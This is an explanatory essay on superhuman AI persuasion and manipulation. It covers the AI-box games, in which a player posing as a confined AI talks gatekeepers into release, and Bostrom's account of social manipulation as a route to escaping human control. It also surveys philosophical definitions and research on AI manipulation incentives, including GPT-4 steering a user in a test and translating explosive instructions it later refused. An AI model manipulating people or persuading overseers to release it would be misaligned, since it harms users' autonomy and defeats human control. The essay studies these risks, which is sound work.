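# Superhuman AI Persuasion and Undetectable Manipulation

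## Where the worry about AI manipulation comes from

Superhuman AI persuasion is the hypothetical ability of artificial intelligence (AI) to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, and to do so clearly better than the best human persuaders. A related worry is undetectable manipulation, in which an AI might influence people by evading or exploiting their judgement without their noticing. They might mistake an opinion the AI had given them for one they had reached themselves. A small group of writers on AI risk has discussed such possibilities since the early 2000s. The head of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has also spoken publicly about superhuman persuasion since 2023.

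The argument has no canonical statement, but four premises carry it:

1. An AI could influence people more strongly than any human can.
2. The people it influenced would not notice.
3. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, would use this ability, or people in control of an AI would.
4. The results could be vast and hard to undo.

Persuasive strength and undetectability don't always occur together. A demagogue is highly persuasive in plain view, while a good deal of advertising has a weak effect and goes unnoticed. Even a well-founded doubt about one premise may not be enough to dismiss the worry, because an AI no more persuasive than a decent salesman might still do great harm if it spoke to a hundred million people at once.

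Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on human reasoning and its errors. Its regulars, many of whom write under pseudonyms, often call themselves rationalists. They try to reason with explicit probabilities and catch their own biases, and many of them think a sufficiently capable AI could end human control over the future. The story they tell most often about AI persuasion predates the forum and did not involve an AI.

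### The AI-box experiment

One early proposal for making a dangerous AI safe was to run it on isolated hardware, with only a narrow channel to the people in charge. *AI Boxing Containment*, a LessWrong wiki page, calls this "boxing" and names two difficulties. The people in charge have to stop the AI from acting on the world, and they have to avoid being talked into letting it out.

Yudkowsky thought the people guarding a confined AI were the weak point. He argued that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. People kept answering that they could just say no, so he offered to play the AI himself. Yudkowsky (2002) described two of these games in *AI-Box Experiments*, posted to a mailing list on 6 July 2002. He played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. In each game the other player was the "gatekeeper",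 with sole power to release the AI. Yudkowsky promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI confined, but both released it.

Those two games had almost no rules beyond secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller protocol. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything inside the story, but may not offer anything real. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words does not count.िt also does not count if the gatekeeper, within the story, lets out technology that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time without help from others, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may even drop out of character. The AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary AI or on its imaginary cure for cancer.

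In theory, this heavily favours the gatekeeper, since a player who reads every message and answers "no" for two hours wins. Yudkowsky said the players are trying to resolve a dispute, not to have a fair contest.

Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky explained in an email three days after the announcement that he did not want readers to look over the transcript and decide that they would not have fallen for it. If they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He has never published the transcripts.

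He then played three more games against people who offered to pay thousands of dollars if he got out. He won the first and lost the next two, bringing his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped, saying that he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. Both losses came in high-stakes games, which suggests that gatekeepers are harder to persuade when money is at stake, but five games are very few. Even if the stakes made no difference, there would be a 30% chance that both losses fell among the three high-stakes games.

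Other people have tried it since. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself. According to LessWrong, he got out in many of the games, but not all. An older version of that page, LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, also lists one game with a public log, between the users MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

The best-documented run belongs to a forum member called Tuxedage, who lost a first game as the AI in January 2013 and then came back for more. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic. Offers of money poured in. Two gatekeepers then paid $300 each to play, a price that would have risen to $750 in all if they had lost, and both held out. Tuxedage, in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, printed the forecasts that everyone had made beforehand:

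| Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper's estimate that the AI player would win | Tuxedage's estimate | Result | Gatekeeper's later estimate of Tuxedage's chance against an average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexei | 2% | 90% | Gatekeeper won | 80% |
| Anonymous | under 1% | 85% | Gatekeeper won | 90% |

Both times, the gatekeepers predicted the result correctly and the would-be escaper was badly overconfident, but the gatekeepers came away shaken. Alexei, who had negotiated a rule change that let him decide the facts of the imaginary world, believed that he would have lost under the original rules. The anonymous player said that the game was meant to prove that winning was trivial, but had refuted it. Tuxedage was less sure, and wondered whether the earlier win had been luck and whether people who had paid $300 were talking themselves into being impressed.

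About a decade later, Datawitch, a software engineer who was certain of winning, lost the game as gatekeeper to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes Ra as smart and charismatic but not excessively so, and concludes that persuasion can be much more powerful than it had seemed.

### How much the games prove

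The games were meant to refute the narrow claim that no amount of skill at talking could get an agent out of a box, because the person at the door can always refuse. A handful of wins is enough to do that. If human beings sometimes manage it in an evening, nobody can rule out that a more capable mind would. The games also show that being unable to imagine an argument that would move you is poor evidence that none exists. Alexei came to see relying on it as "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded".

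Secrecy is the first reason it is hard to conclude more. One commenter on Datawitch's post listed explanations that an outsider cannot rule out: a private bribe, a gatekeeper who gave in to publicise the dangers of AI, or a method that depends on something no real boxed AI would have. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Third parties did read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players kept to the rules, so those games are less likely to have been invented. Secrecy can also be defended, because Datawitch had said things in the game that were not for publication, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy.

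The players were also not a typical sample. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. His three later opponents seemed to him merely curious, but the money tempted him to play them anyway. Tuxedage played the highest bidders. Many gatekeepers came from a community that prides itself on following strange arguments where they lead. A reader of Tuxedage's report suggested that they might be "too capable of taking arguments seriously", a weakness most people do not share. Reporting is selective too. Two commenters on Datawitch's post said they had won easily as gatekeepers, and one wondered how many such wins go unreported because nobody finds them interesting.

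A gatekeeper may also have little to lose, since releasing a pretend AI harms no one. The person who lost Yudkowsky's first expensive game later said they had planned to ignore the money because they were interested in the methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Another sceptic offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that they could hold out against any human, and predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, an AI player with a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning would profit on average.

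*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises the same doubt by asking why guards so seldom let clever prisoners go if a clever talker can get out of a box half the time. Part of the answer is that a guard can walk away from the conversation, which a gatekeeper cannot, and would lose his job and perhaps his liberty for opening the door. The comparison probably shows that the success rates in the games would fall a long way if release had real consequences. It does not show that they would fall to zero, much less what they would be if the talker were cleverer than a prisoner.

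The effect also may not last. When asked later whether letting Tuxedage out still seemed right, SoundLogic said on reflection that it did not, and described going through a phase of wanting to do it. A temporary change of mind would be enough for a boxed AI, which needs to be released only once, but would be much less useful to an AI that needed people's support for years.

Two limits of the games matter more for the wider argument. First, believers in superhuman persuasion gain an example when the gatekeeper loses, but they can dismiss a win by saying that the other player was only human. Datawitch admitted expecting a real superintelligence to get out whatever happened in the game. Second, the games don't test concealed manipulation, in which the target thinks the manipulator is neutral. The gatekeeper knows from the first message that the other player wants one particular thing and will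 use any means to get it.

### From the box to persuasion tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the worry beyond an AI persuading a guard to release it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategy, technological research and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary from a reading group on the book, describes social manipulation as useful for escaping human control, winning support and encouraging courses of action that the AI wants. An AI that lacked this skill but was good at AI research might develop it for itself, so tests of an early version's social skills would be weak evidence about a later version's.

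Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, feared a more mundane danger that doesn't require an escaping superintelligence. He imagined systems into which anyone could type a conclusion and a target audience and get back the most convincing arguments for it. Nobody could then join a discussion, online or off, without risking that someone else would rewrite their values. Another forum writer, Benquo, answered that most people may already live in such a world and have learned to treat a clever argument from a stranger as a security risk. They ignore its content and look at whether the speaker seems to be on their side. If that is right, the defence is old and fairly robust, though it also keeps people from benefiting from good arguments.

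When Wei Dai's fear took hold on the forum, language models were making it possible for an engineer to picture building his machine. A language model is an AI system that produces text, and developers make one in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, a program with billions of adjustable numbers repeatedly guesses the next word (strictly a "token", a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each guess, the developer shifts the numbers slightly so that the guess would have been better. The resulting program can plausibly continue almost any kind of writing, including sales pitches, sermons and propaganda, because the text it learned from is full of them.

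Next the developer trains the model by reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, something scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics or programming, a computer can check the answer. For conversation, people compare two answers and choose the better one. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often train a second model to predict their choices and use it to do the scoring. The "reward" is only a number, and the procedure doesn't require the model to want it.

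Training strengthens whatever scored well, including habits no one intended. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer flattering ones, flattery becomes more common. A company could also reward time spent in conversation, purchases, or changes in a user's stated opinions, and training would then favor whatever text produces those results. After training, anyone with access can steer the model through its instructions (the "prompt"), so the same model can serve as a tutor or a campaigner, in many thousands of copies.

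In November 2020, a few months after OpenAI's model GPT-3 had made the worry vivid, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo grouped AI systems that could influence people under the name "persuasion tools". Some already existed in weak form, such as software that analyses audiences for advertisers and feeds that choose what people read. Others were guesses about the near future, such as chatbots retrained to promote a cause, or a "coach" that watches a conversation and advises one side on what to say. His central argument was that a system with records of millions of conversations could learn strategies that take more trial and error on a particular type of person than a human could do in a lifetime. Language models also made it easy to estimate a person's ideology from what they write, which gives developers a training target. Because none of this requires AI that matches humans at everything, he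 thought powerful persuasion tools might well arrive before such AI.

Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them. He also expected society to become somewhat worse at reasoning together, though not massively so. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment as usually conceived. Even a small decline troubled him, because a public that reasons worse is less likely to notice and fix the other dangers of AI, and the chance to prevent a catastrophe could be lost well before any machine seized power. A reader objected that print and radio had also helped propagandists at first and only later helped spread the truth. Kokotajlo replied that science and the stock market seem to move towards the truth, and that religion and politics do not. Beth Barnes followed in 2021 with a longer report on the risks of AI persuasion.

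The idea reached a mass audience on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in a post that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, with possibly "very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* shows the post with 3.7 million views, and news outlets covered it within days, including Fox News in Lee (2023), *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. The post was a single sentence and offered no evidence. If Altman is right, AI will become superhuman at persuasion while it is still worse than people at much else, and people may not be on their guard. Two years later, he was more worried about AI that persuades people by accident than about AI that sets out to take over, according to the summary of a podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's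 *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

LessWrong contributors disagree about how far AI persuasion could go. The forum post *levels of superpersuasion*, which ranks possible persuaders from subhuman upwards, rejects the idea that great intelligence can bring about any outcome through a single channel of text or sound. It says anything beyond the equivalent of a charismatic leader who could tailor the message to each follower, or be in many places at once, would be surprising.

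## How manipulation differs from persuasion, deception and coercion

A charismatic leader who tailors a message to each follower may be manipulating them, or may be good at finding the reasons each of them cares about. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what makes the difference, without settling it. The disagreement matters for AI because, on one influential definition, an attempt at manipulation fails as soon as its target notices it.

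### Four kinds of influence

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. If a friend tells you a car is cheap to run and shows you the figures, you can check them. Coercion works by threat or force. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), notes that people under coercion still have alternatives, such as paying a fine, going to jail or trying to flee, but no acceptable one. Coercion, like rational persuasion, is usually open, since a robber wants you to understand the threat.

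Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, and on most accounts it must be intentional. It doesn't require a lie. In Sunstein's example, a seller truthfully cites "dozens of satisfied customers" for a painkiller that no evidence supports.

Manipulation overlaps with deception and, as pressure increases, can become coercion. Someone who invents a visit from a parent to get their partner to clean the house is both deceiving and manipulating them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, use a case like this to argue that deception is one kind of manipulation. Sunstein, who wants a definition that lawmakers could use, prefers to keep the two separate. Manipulation without deception is easy to find. When Sunstein's grandmother wanted a visit, she told his mother, "We'll probably die soon." His mother felt manipulated, though nobody had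 tried to deceive her. A friend who threatens to sulk is applying some pressure, which would become coercion if the threat were grave enough.

Four hard cases help to separate the rival definitions of manipulation:

- **An open guilt trip.** Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels her trip. The case comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill.
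- **A sound argument picked because it will work.** A campaigner gives you a good argument only because software predicted that it would move you. A bad argument with a better score would have done as well.
- **A doctor's reassuring tone.** A surgeon speaks slowly and warmly so that a frightened patient will agree to an operation.
- **Flattery the target sees through.** A salesman who praises everyone's taste praises yours. You know exactly why, feel pleased anyway, and buy the coat.

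### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle surveys definitions of manipulation. He imagines that Irving has failed to convince Tonya with reasons and tries other tactics, such as charming her, exaggerating, nagging, or making her doubt her own judgement. Each of these could reasonably be called manipulation. A definition would be too narrow if it excluded most of them, and too broad if it included dressing up for a job interview.

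Some definitions treat manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. The clearest case is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message people don't consciously notice makes them want a Coke. Such advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning so completely, because she thinks about her guilt, or about what her friends will say, and then decides. A looser definition that covers any non-rational influence would include his tactics, but it would also include graphic warnings about smoking and moral appeals to imagine yourself in someone else's place.

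Some philosophers have therefore dropped the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses the target's own reasoning against them, so that they respond worse to the reasons that really apply. This account fits a skilful manipulator better than the picture of a hidden message does. But Noggle points out that there are many notions of a reason (moral, prudential, objective, subjective and so on), and the definition is hard to assess until somebody says which ones count.

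Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Deception gives a person a faulty belief, and on this view manipulation can also give them a faulty desire, emotion or pattern of attention. In 1996 Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of the norms that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The model case is Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello murderously jealous though Othello has no reason to be.

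Defenders of the trickery view disagree about whose standards count. If the manipulator's own standards count, Mike isn't manipulating Janice, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. If the standard is objective, he probably is, because a holiday in New York is not a serious wrong. On either standard, the view has trouble accounting for nagging. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times makes the parent want the asking to stop, but doesn't give the parent a false belief or a misplaced emotion.

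Nagging is the best example in support of defining manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who doubts that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. This definition leaves out trickery, since someone can misdirect you without pressuring you. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore hold only that some manipulation consists of pressure.

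In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as working either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers many more cases than either idea alone, but doesn't explain why trickery and pressure both count as manipulation. Noggle argued in 2025 that both work by producing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent buys a child a phone for a moment's peace. Sunstein is wary of this account because a manipulator can also prevent a mistake. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gave up on a strict definition. He thinks that cases of manipulation resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, and that the metaphor of operating a person like a machine underlies them all.

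### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues, writing about targeted advertising and political campaigns online, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This explains why people who find out later feel "played". It also explains why online platforms look dangerous, since they record people's habits and moods and can adjust what each person sees. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could tell when teenagers felt stressed or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them.

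Guilt trips are the obvious difficulty for the view that manipulation is hidden, because Janice can see what Mike is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that people who guilt or tempt others openly are usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. Once you know that someone is trying to influence you, you can take it into account like any other fact. On this view, Mike has at most attempted manipulation.

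In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, rejects the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. He cites Barnhill's guilt trip and other cases in which the target sees what is going on and gives in anyway. In one case, from Moti Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding the reason. She understands the scheme throughout, but she relapses after a stressful event and loses the promotion.

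Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, then whether a salesman has manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer is, or on luck. Klenk thinks this puts responsibility in the wrong place. It suggests that victims could have prevented the manipulation, and perhaps should have, and it tempts governments to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. This argument seems weaker than the examples. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can still blame a failed attempt to manipulate, just as people blame a gunman who tries to kill someone and misses, though he hasn't committed murder. They have no such easy answer to the relapse example, where the influence was open and succeeded.

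Influence can be hidden in several ways. A person may not notice it, may notice it but misunderstand how it works, or may understand how it works but be wrong about its purpose. Radim Belohrad thinks that manipulators always hide their real intentions. Unlike the gatekeeper in an AI-box game, someone who asks a chatbot for advice may be wrong about the purpose. They know that the answer may influence them, but may not know that the chatbot's owner profits more from one answer than another.

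### Indifference to reasons and respect for choice

Klenk's own proposal shifts attention from what the target notices to what the manipulator cares about. On his definition, people act manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

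He first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he renamed it indifference, because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

Under this definition, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if its designers would have sent them even if they showed users no reason to meditate, because reminders keep people using the app. The definition works well for the open cases, but it is very broad. It includes much of selling and parenting, because parents often care more about getting something done than about showing a small child the reasons for it. Klenk accepts this and adds that manipulation isn't always wrong. That position is consistent, but it makes the claim that an AI is manipulative much less alarming.

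Sunstein ties manipulation more closely to wrongdoing. His simplest definition of it is trickery that fails to respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Because guilt trips often involve no trickery, he also offers a wider definition that replaces "trickery" with "influence". In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he demonstrated a guilt trip and called it "an act of manipulation". He said that if people disliked his book, he would be so dispirited that, with two children and two dogs, he didn't know how he would cope.

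Sunstein admits that the wider version is too wide. Talking down to people fails to respect their capacity for choice, but it isn't necessarily manipulation. Good decisions also don't always rest on deliberation. A girl who cries because her mother will miss her school play may be showing how much it matters to her, and her mother ought to take that into account. If the girl is faking the tears, she is manipulating her mother. Sunstein also thinks manipulation comes in degrees. A doctor might say that a drug halves your risk of a stroke when it cuts the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. This is true, but the doctor has chosen the more frightening way to put it, and Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call that mild manipulation.

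Few of these philosophers have ruled on all four hard cases, but their definitions imply roughly these answers to whether each is manipulation:

| Definition | Open guilt trip | Sound argument picked because it will work | Doctor's reassuring tone | Flattery seen through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that wholly bypasses reason | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
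| Trickery | If the guilt is excessive | No | If the danger then feels smaller than it is | If you still like the salesman more than you should |
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No, at most a failed attempt | Only if the choice of argument exploits a weakness | Only if it exploits the patient's fear unnoticed | No, at most a failed attempt |
| Indifference to reasons | If Mike doesn't care whether Janice sees a reason | Yes | If the surgeon doesn't care whether the patient sees the reasons | Yes |
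| Disrespect for reflective choice | Yes | Probably not | If it replaces thought instead of making it easier | Probably |

The case of the sound argument matters most for AI, because a system trained to persuade would choose arguments for their effect, whether or not they were sound. Only Klenk's definition makes this manipulation outright. But it is odd to call someone a victim when they have received a good reason and can check it. Klenk can answer that he defines only what manipulators do and leaves open what has to happen to their targets. The speaker's indifference to reasons also matters more over many conversations than in one, because an indifferent speaker will use sound arguments only as long as they work best.

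### Brainwashing by calm conversation

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a case that fits poorly under most of these definitions. His LessWrong post *Hacking humans* (2017) lists three things people might mean by an AI "hacking" a human: getting the person to take a specific action, changing the person's values, or overwhelming their independence so completely that they become a weak extension of the AI. Philosophers of free will have long discussed something like the third, in which a manipulator reprograms most of a person's mind, usually through brain engineering, supernatural intervention or brainwashing.

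A commenter called Dagon asked whether an AI would be so different from a very charismatic human. Armstrong replied that people often distinguish methods of persuasion by how well they work. They accept a quiet, rational chat for twenty minutes, consider raving to a large mob dubious, and call it brainwashing to keep someone awake for twenty days and nights while repeating the same thing. He feared that an AI could change people as brainwashing does while using only the "safe" methods. If so, a rule that allowed quiet conversation and banned everything harsher would not protect people from it.

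Dagon asked whether effectiveness was really the only reason people condemn brainwashing. Armstrong said no, but was fairly sure it played a part. Dagon's doubt seems justified. Keeping someone awake for twenty days would be monstrous even if it changed none of their beliefs, so the method is wrong whether or not it works. Great power over belief can't be wrong in itself, because a mathematical proof convinces nearly everyone who can follow it, yet nobody calls it brainwashing.

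A proof is harmless because it can convince people only of what is true. Armstrong's last reply to Dagon comes close to this point. He wrote that if an AI could convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, then those conditions don't sufficiently constrain the AI's power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. If a calm twenty-minute conversation convinced you that a treaty was wise, and another could have convinced you just as firmly that it was foolish, the merits of the treaty didn't decide what you believe, however reasonable the conversation felt.

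By that standard, the calm chat would usually be manipulation, even though the AI would not pressure you and might not say anything false. You would no longer be responding to the reasons that apply, and you would be mistaken about why you had changed your mind. Sunstein's definition is harder to apply, because the AI would seem to be inviting the reflection that he wants to protect.

However, the test concerns what an AI could do, and an AI with this power might sometimes use it only to explain something honestly. Armstrong also offered the test as a sufficient sign of trouble, not a necessary one, so an AI that could convince half of all people of most things might be dangerous without meeting his condition. Reading one transcript is not enough to apply the test, because it also requires seeing how well the AI did when it argued for the opposite conclusion. Another commenter, Han, doubted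 that such an AI would arise, because it would have to understand people's social feelings better than people do themselves.

### The definitions AI researchers use

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for calling a chatbot's output manipulative. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone does, believes or prefers; it must work by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it must be likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. The paper classes output that relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence as rational persuasion. The conditions for manipulation don't mention intention, so researchers can apply them without deciding whether a machine can have intentions. They also don't require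 the influence to be hidden, although Daniel Susser, one of the co-authors, defined manipulation as hidden influence in earlier work.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, caused by how the influence works. Outcome harm is any bad result that follows. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI might give someone excellent reasons to eat better, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, makes a related distinction between the insult to people's dignity and the loss when someone else's choice replaces their own. Process harm explains why you might object to Armstrong's calm chat even if it left you with a true and useful belief.

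AI companies' usage policies mostly target outcomes, such as self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to also address the process of persuasion, partly because outcomes vary widely between people. Advice to count calories may help one user and harm another who is underweight. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

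Jones and Bergen's (2024) review of research on persuasion by language models, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, follows the hidden-influence view instead. It defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception as the kind that works by inducing false beliefs. A chatbot that openly guilt-trips a user into staying online could therefore be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition but not under Jones and Bergen's. Two teams using these different definitions could report different rates of manipulation from the same transcripts.

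The choice of definition also affects the second premise of the worry, that people would not notice. If manipulation has to be hidden, this premise is true by definition of all successful manipulation, whether by a car dealer or an advanced AI. Researchers would still have to find out how often AI could influence people this way and whether anyone besides the target could detect it. If manipulation can be open, they also have to find out by experiment how often people notice it and whether noticing helps. The alcoholic's relapse suggests that noticing doesn't always help. The broader definition seems more useful for judging the risk because it leaves those questions open. Still, the hidden-influence view implies that surveys asking users whether an AI has manipulated them will miss the people it fooled most completely.

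## Whether an AI can manipulate without intending to

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires an intention, and Klenk's requires an aim. A chatbot may have no aims, and philosophers disagree about whether it could have any. One solution is to look for intentions in the people behind it, which works well enough when a scammer has a language model write fraudulent emails. But Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, imagines a political campaign that sends voters individual messages written by a model, some of which might mislead people without anyone on the staff intending it or even knowing. Klenk, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), thinks unintended manipulation may be a much greater threat than deliberate manipulation by people using AI.

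### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask when a system might manipulate people without its designers wanting it to. They describe manipulation along four axes and collect ways of measuring each:

| Axis | Meaning | A way to measure it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing people would raise the system's reward in training | Draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person | It may be unclear what belongs in the diagram |
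| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves an objective | Change the situation and see whether the system adapts so as to keep its influence | Researchers don't agree on what counts as planning |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Ask people, or test how well they understand the system | People may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes |
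| Harm | The influence leaves the person worse off | Compare the person with how they would have changed without the system | Someone has to decide which changes are bad, and what "without the system" means |

A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. A video service rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to steer people into very long series, because people who have already spent hours on a series tend to keep watching. If its training is short or its data is poor, it may never learn that strategy. It may also do something manipulative by chance while trying random actions. Carroll and colleagues use intent to distinguish such accidents from systematic manipulation.

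They think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it and don't accept it. This definition of coercion seems wrong, because the colleague who drank in front of a recovering alcoholic did so openly and without her consent, but never threatened her or took away her other options.

An earlier version of the paper combined the axes into a definition, under which a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" were meant to let researchers apply the definition without deciding whether machines have minds. The version published in late 2023 keeps the axes but drops the definition. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the meaning of "as if" isn't clear. Tarsney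 objects that a system's behaviour might fit no coherent set of incentives and still push people consistently in one direction. A chatbot that had merely picked up sales talk from its training text might do this.

### What the system would otherwise have done

Ward and his co-authors replace "as if" with a test. Suppose an agent chose one action over another, and a certain outcome followed. The agent intended that outcome if the other action would have been at least as good for the agent had it produced the same outcome.

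In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

The same test works on a recommender that makes its users more predictable, an incentive that Carroll and colleagues mention. Suppose a video service scores one point for each evening that a user watches something. The user likes comedies and dramas equally, and the service often guesses wrong about which one they want. It can keep showing both, or it can show only dramas for a week. The user finds that week a little dull but comes out of it wanting dramas nearly every night. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

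| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show both kinds | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Show only dramas in week 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Show both kinds, but the user's taste narrows anyway | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The service shows only dramas, because 9 beats 8. In the last row, the user's taste is narrowed even if the service shows both kinds. Showing both would then score 10, so the service would have no reason to put the user through the dull week. By this test, it intended to narrow the user's taste. The user may also have learned the names of several actors. If the user had been going to learn them anyway, the totals would still be 8 and 9 and the service would still have shown only dramas, so it didn't intend to teach them. The full definition allows for several reasons at once, and it excludes side effects by requiring the set of outcomes held fixed to be as small as possible.

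Because outsiders seldom know a real system's scores, Ward and his co-authors also give a behavioural version of the test, in which they bring about the outcome themselves and see whether the system changes course. They told OpenAI's model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user suggested a banana unprompted, but continued when the user suggested an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

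The test's main weakness is that it is hard to change only one thing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked for an English version, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named them, or the name may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm. The researchers accept that their test assumes a system that adapts reliably to its situation, and observers who know how the system represents that situation. They are unsure how far language models meet the first condition.

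A definition based on intent also affects design. In a forum post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence. They suggest training a recommender on the feedback that users would have given if it had not changed their preferences. In the example above, the week of dramas would then earn at most 3 and 4 points, or 7 in all, and the service would show both kinds. Changing people's tastes doesn't raise such a system's score, so on this definition it can't manipulate them. It can still change their tastes by accident. The post concedes that the method does not prevent echo chambers, and a user who ends up in one might not care much whether the recommender intended it.

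### Judging a statement by its effect

Tarsney defines manipulation without reference to the machine's mind. If a system can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers, he writes, it is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". On his definition, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move people's behaviour further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the publicly available information relevant to a choice and have had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is.

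A statement is deceptive if it moves a person's beliefs further from what they would believe after considering all the available evidence. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a supplement works, and would put it at 60% after reading everything available. A claim that lowers your estimate to 20% is deceptive. A claim that raises it to 95% is also deceptive, because it leaves you 35 points from your considered view instead of 30.

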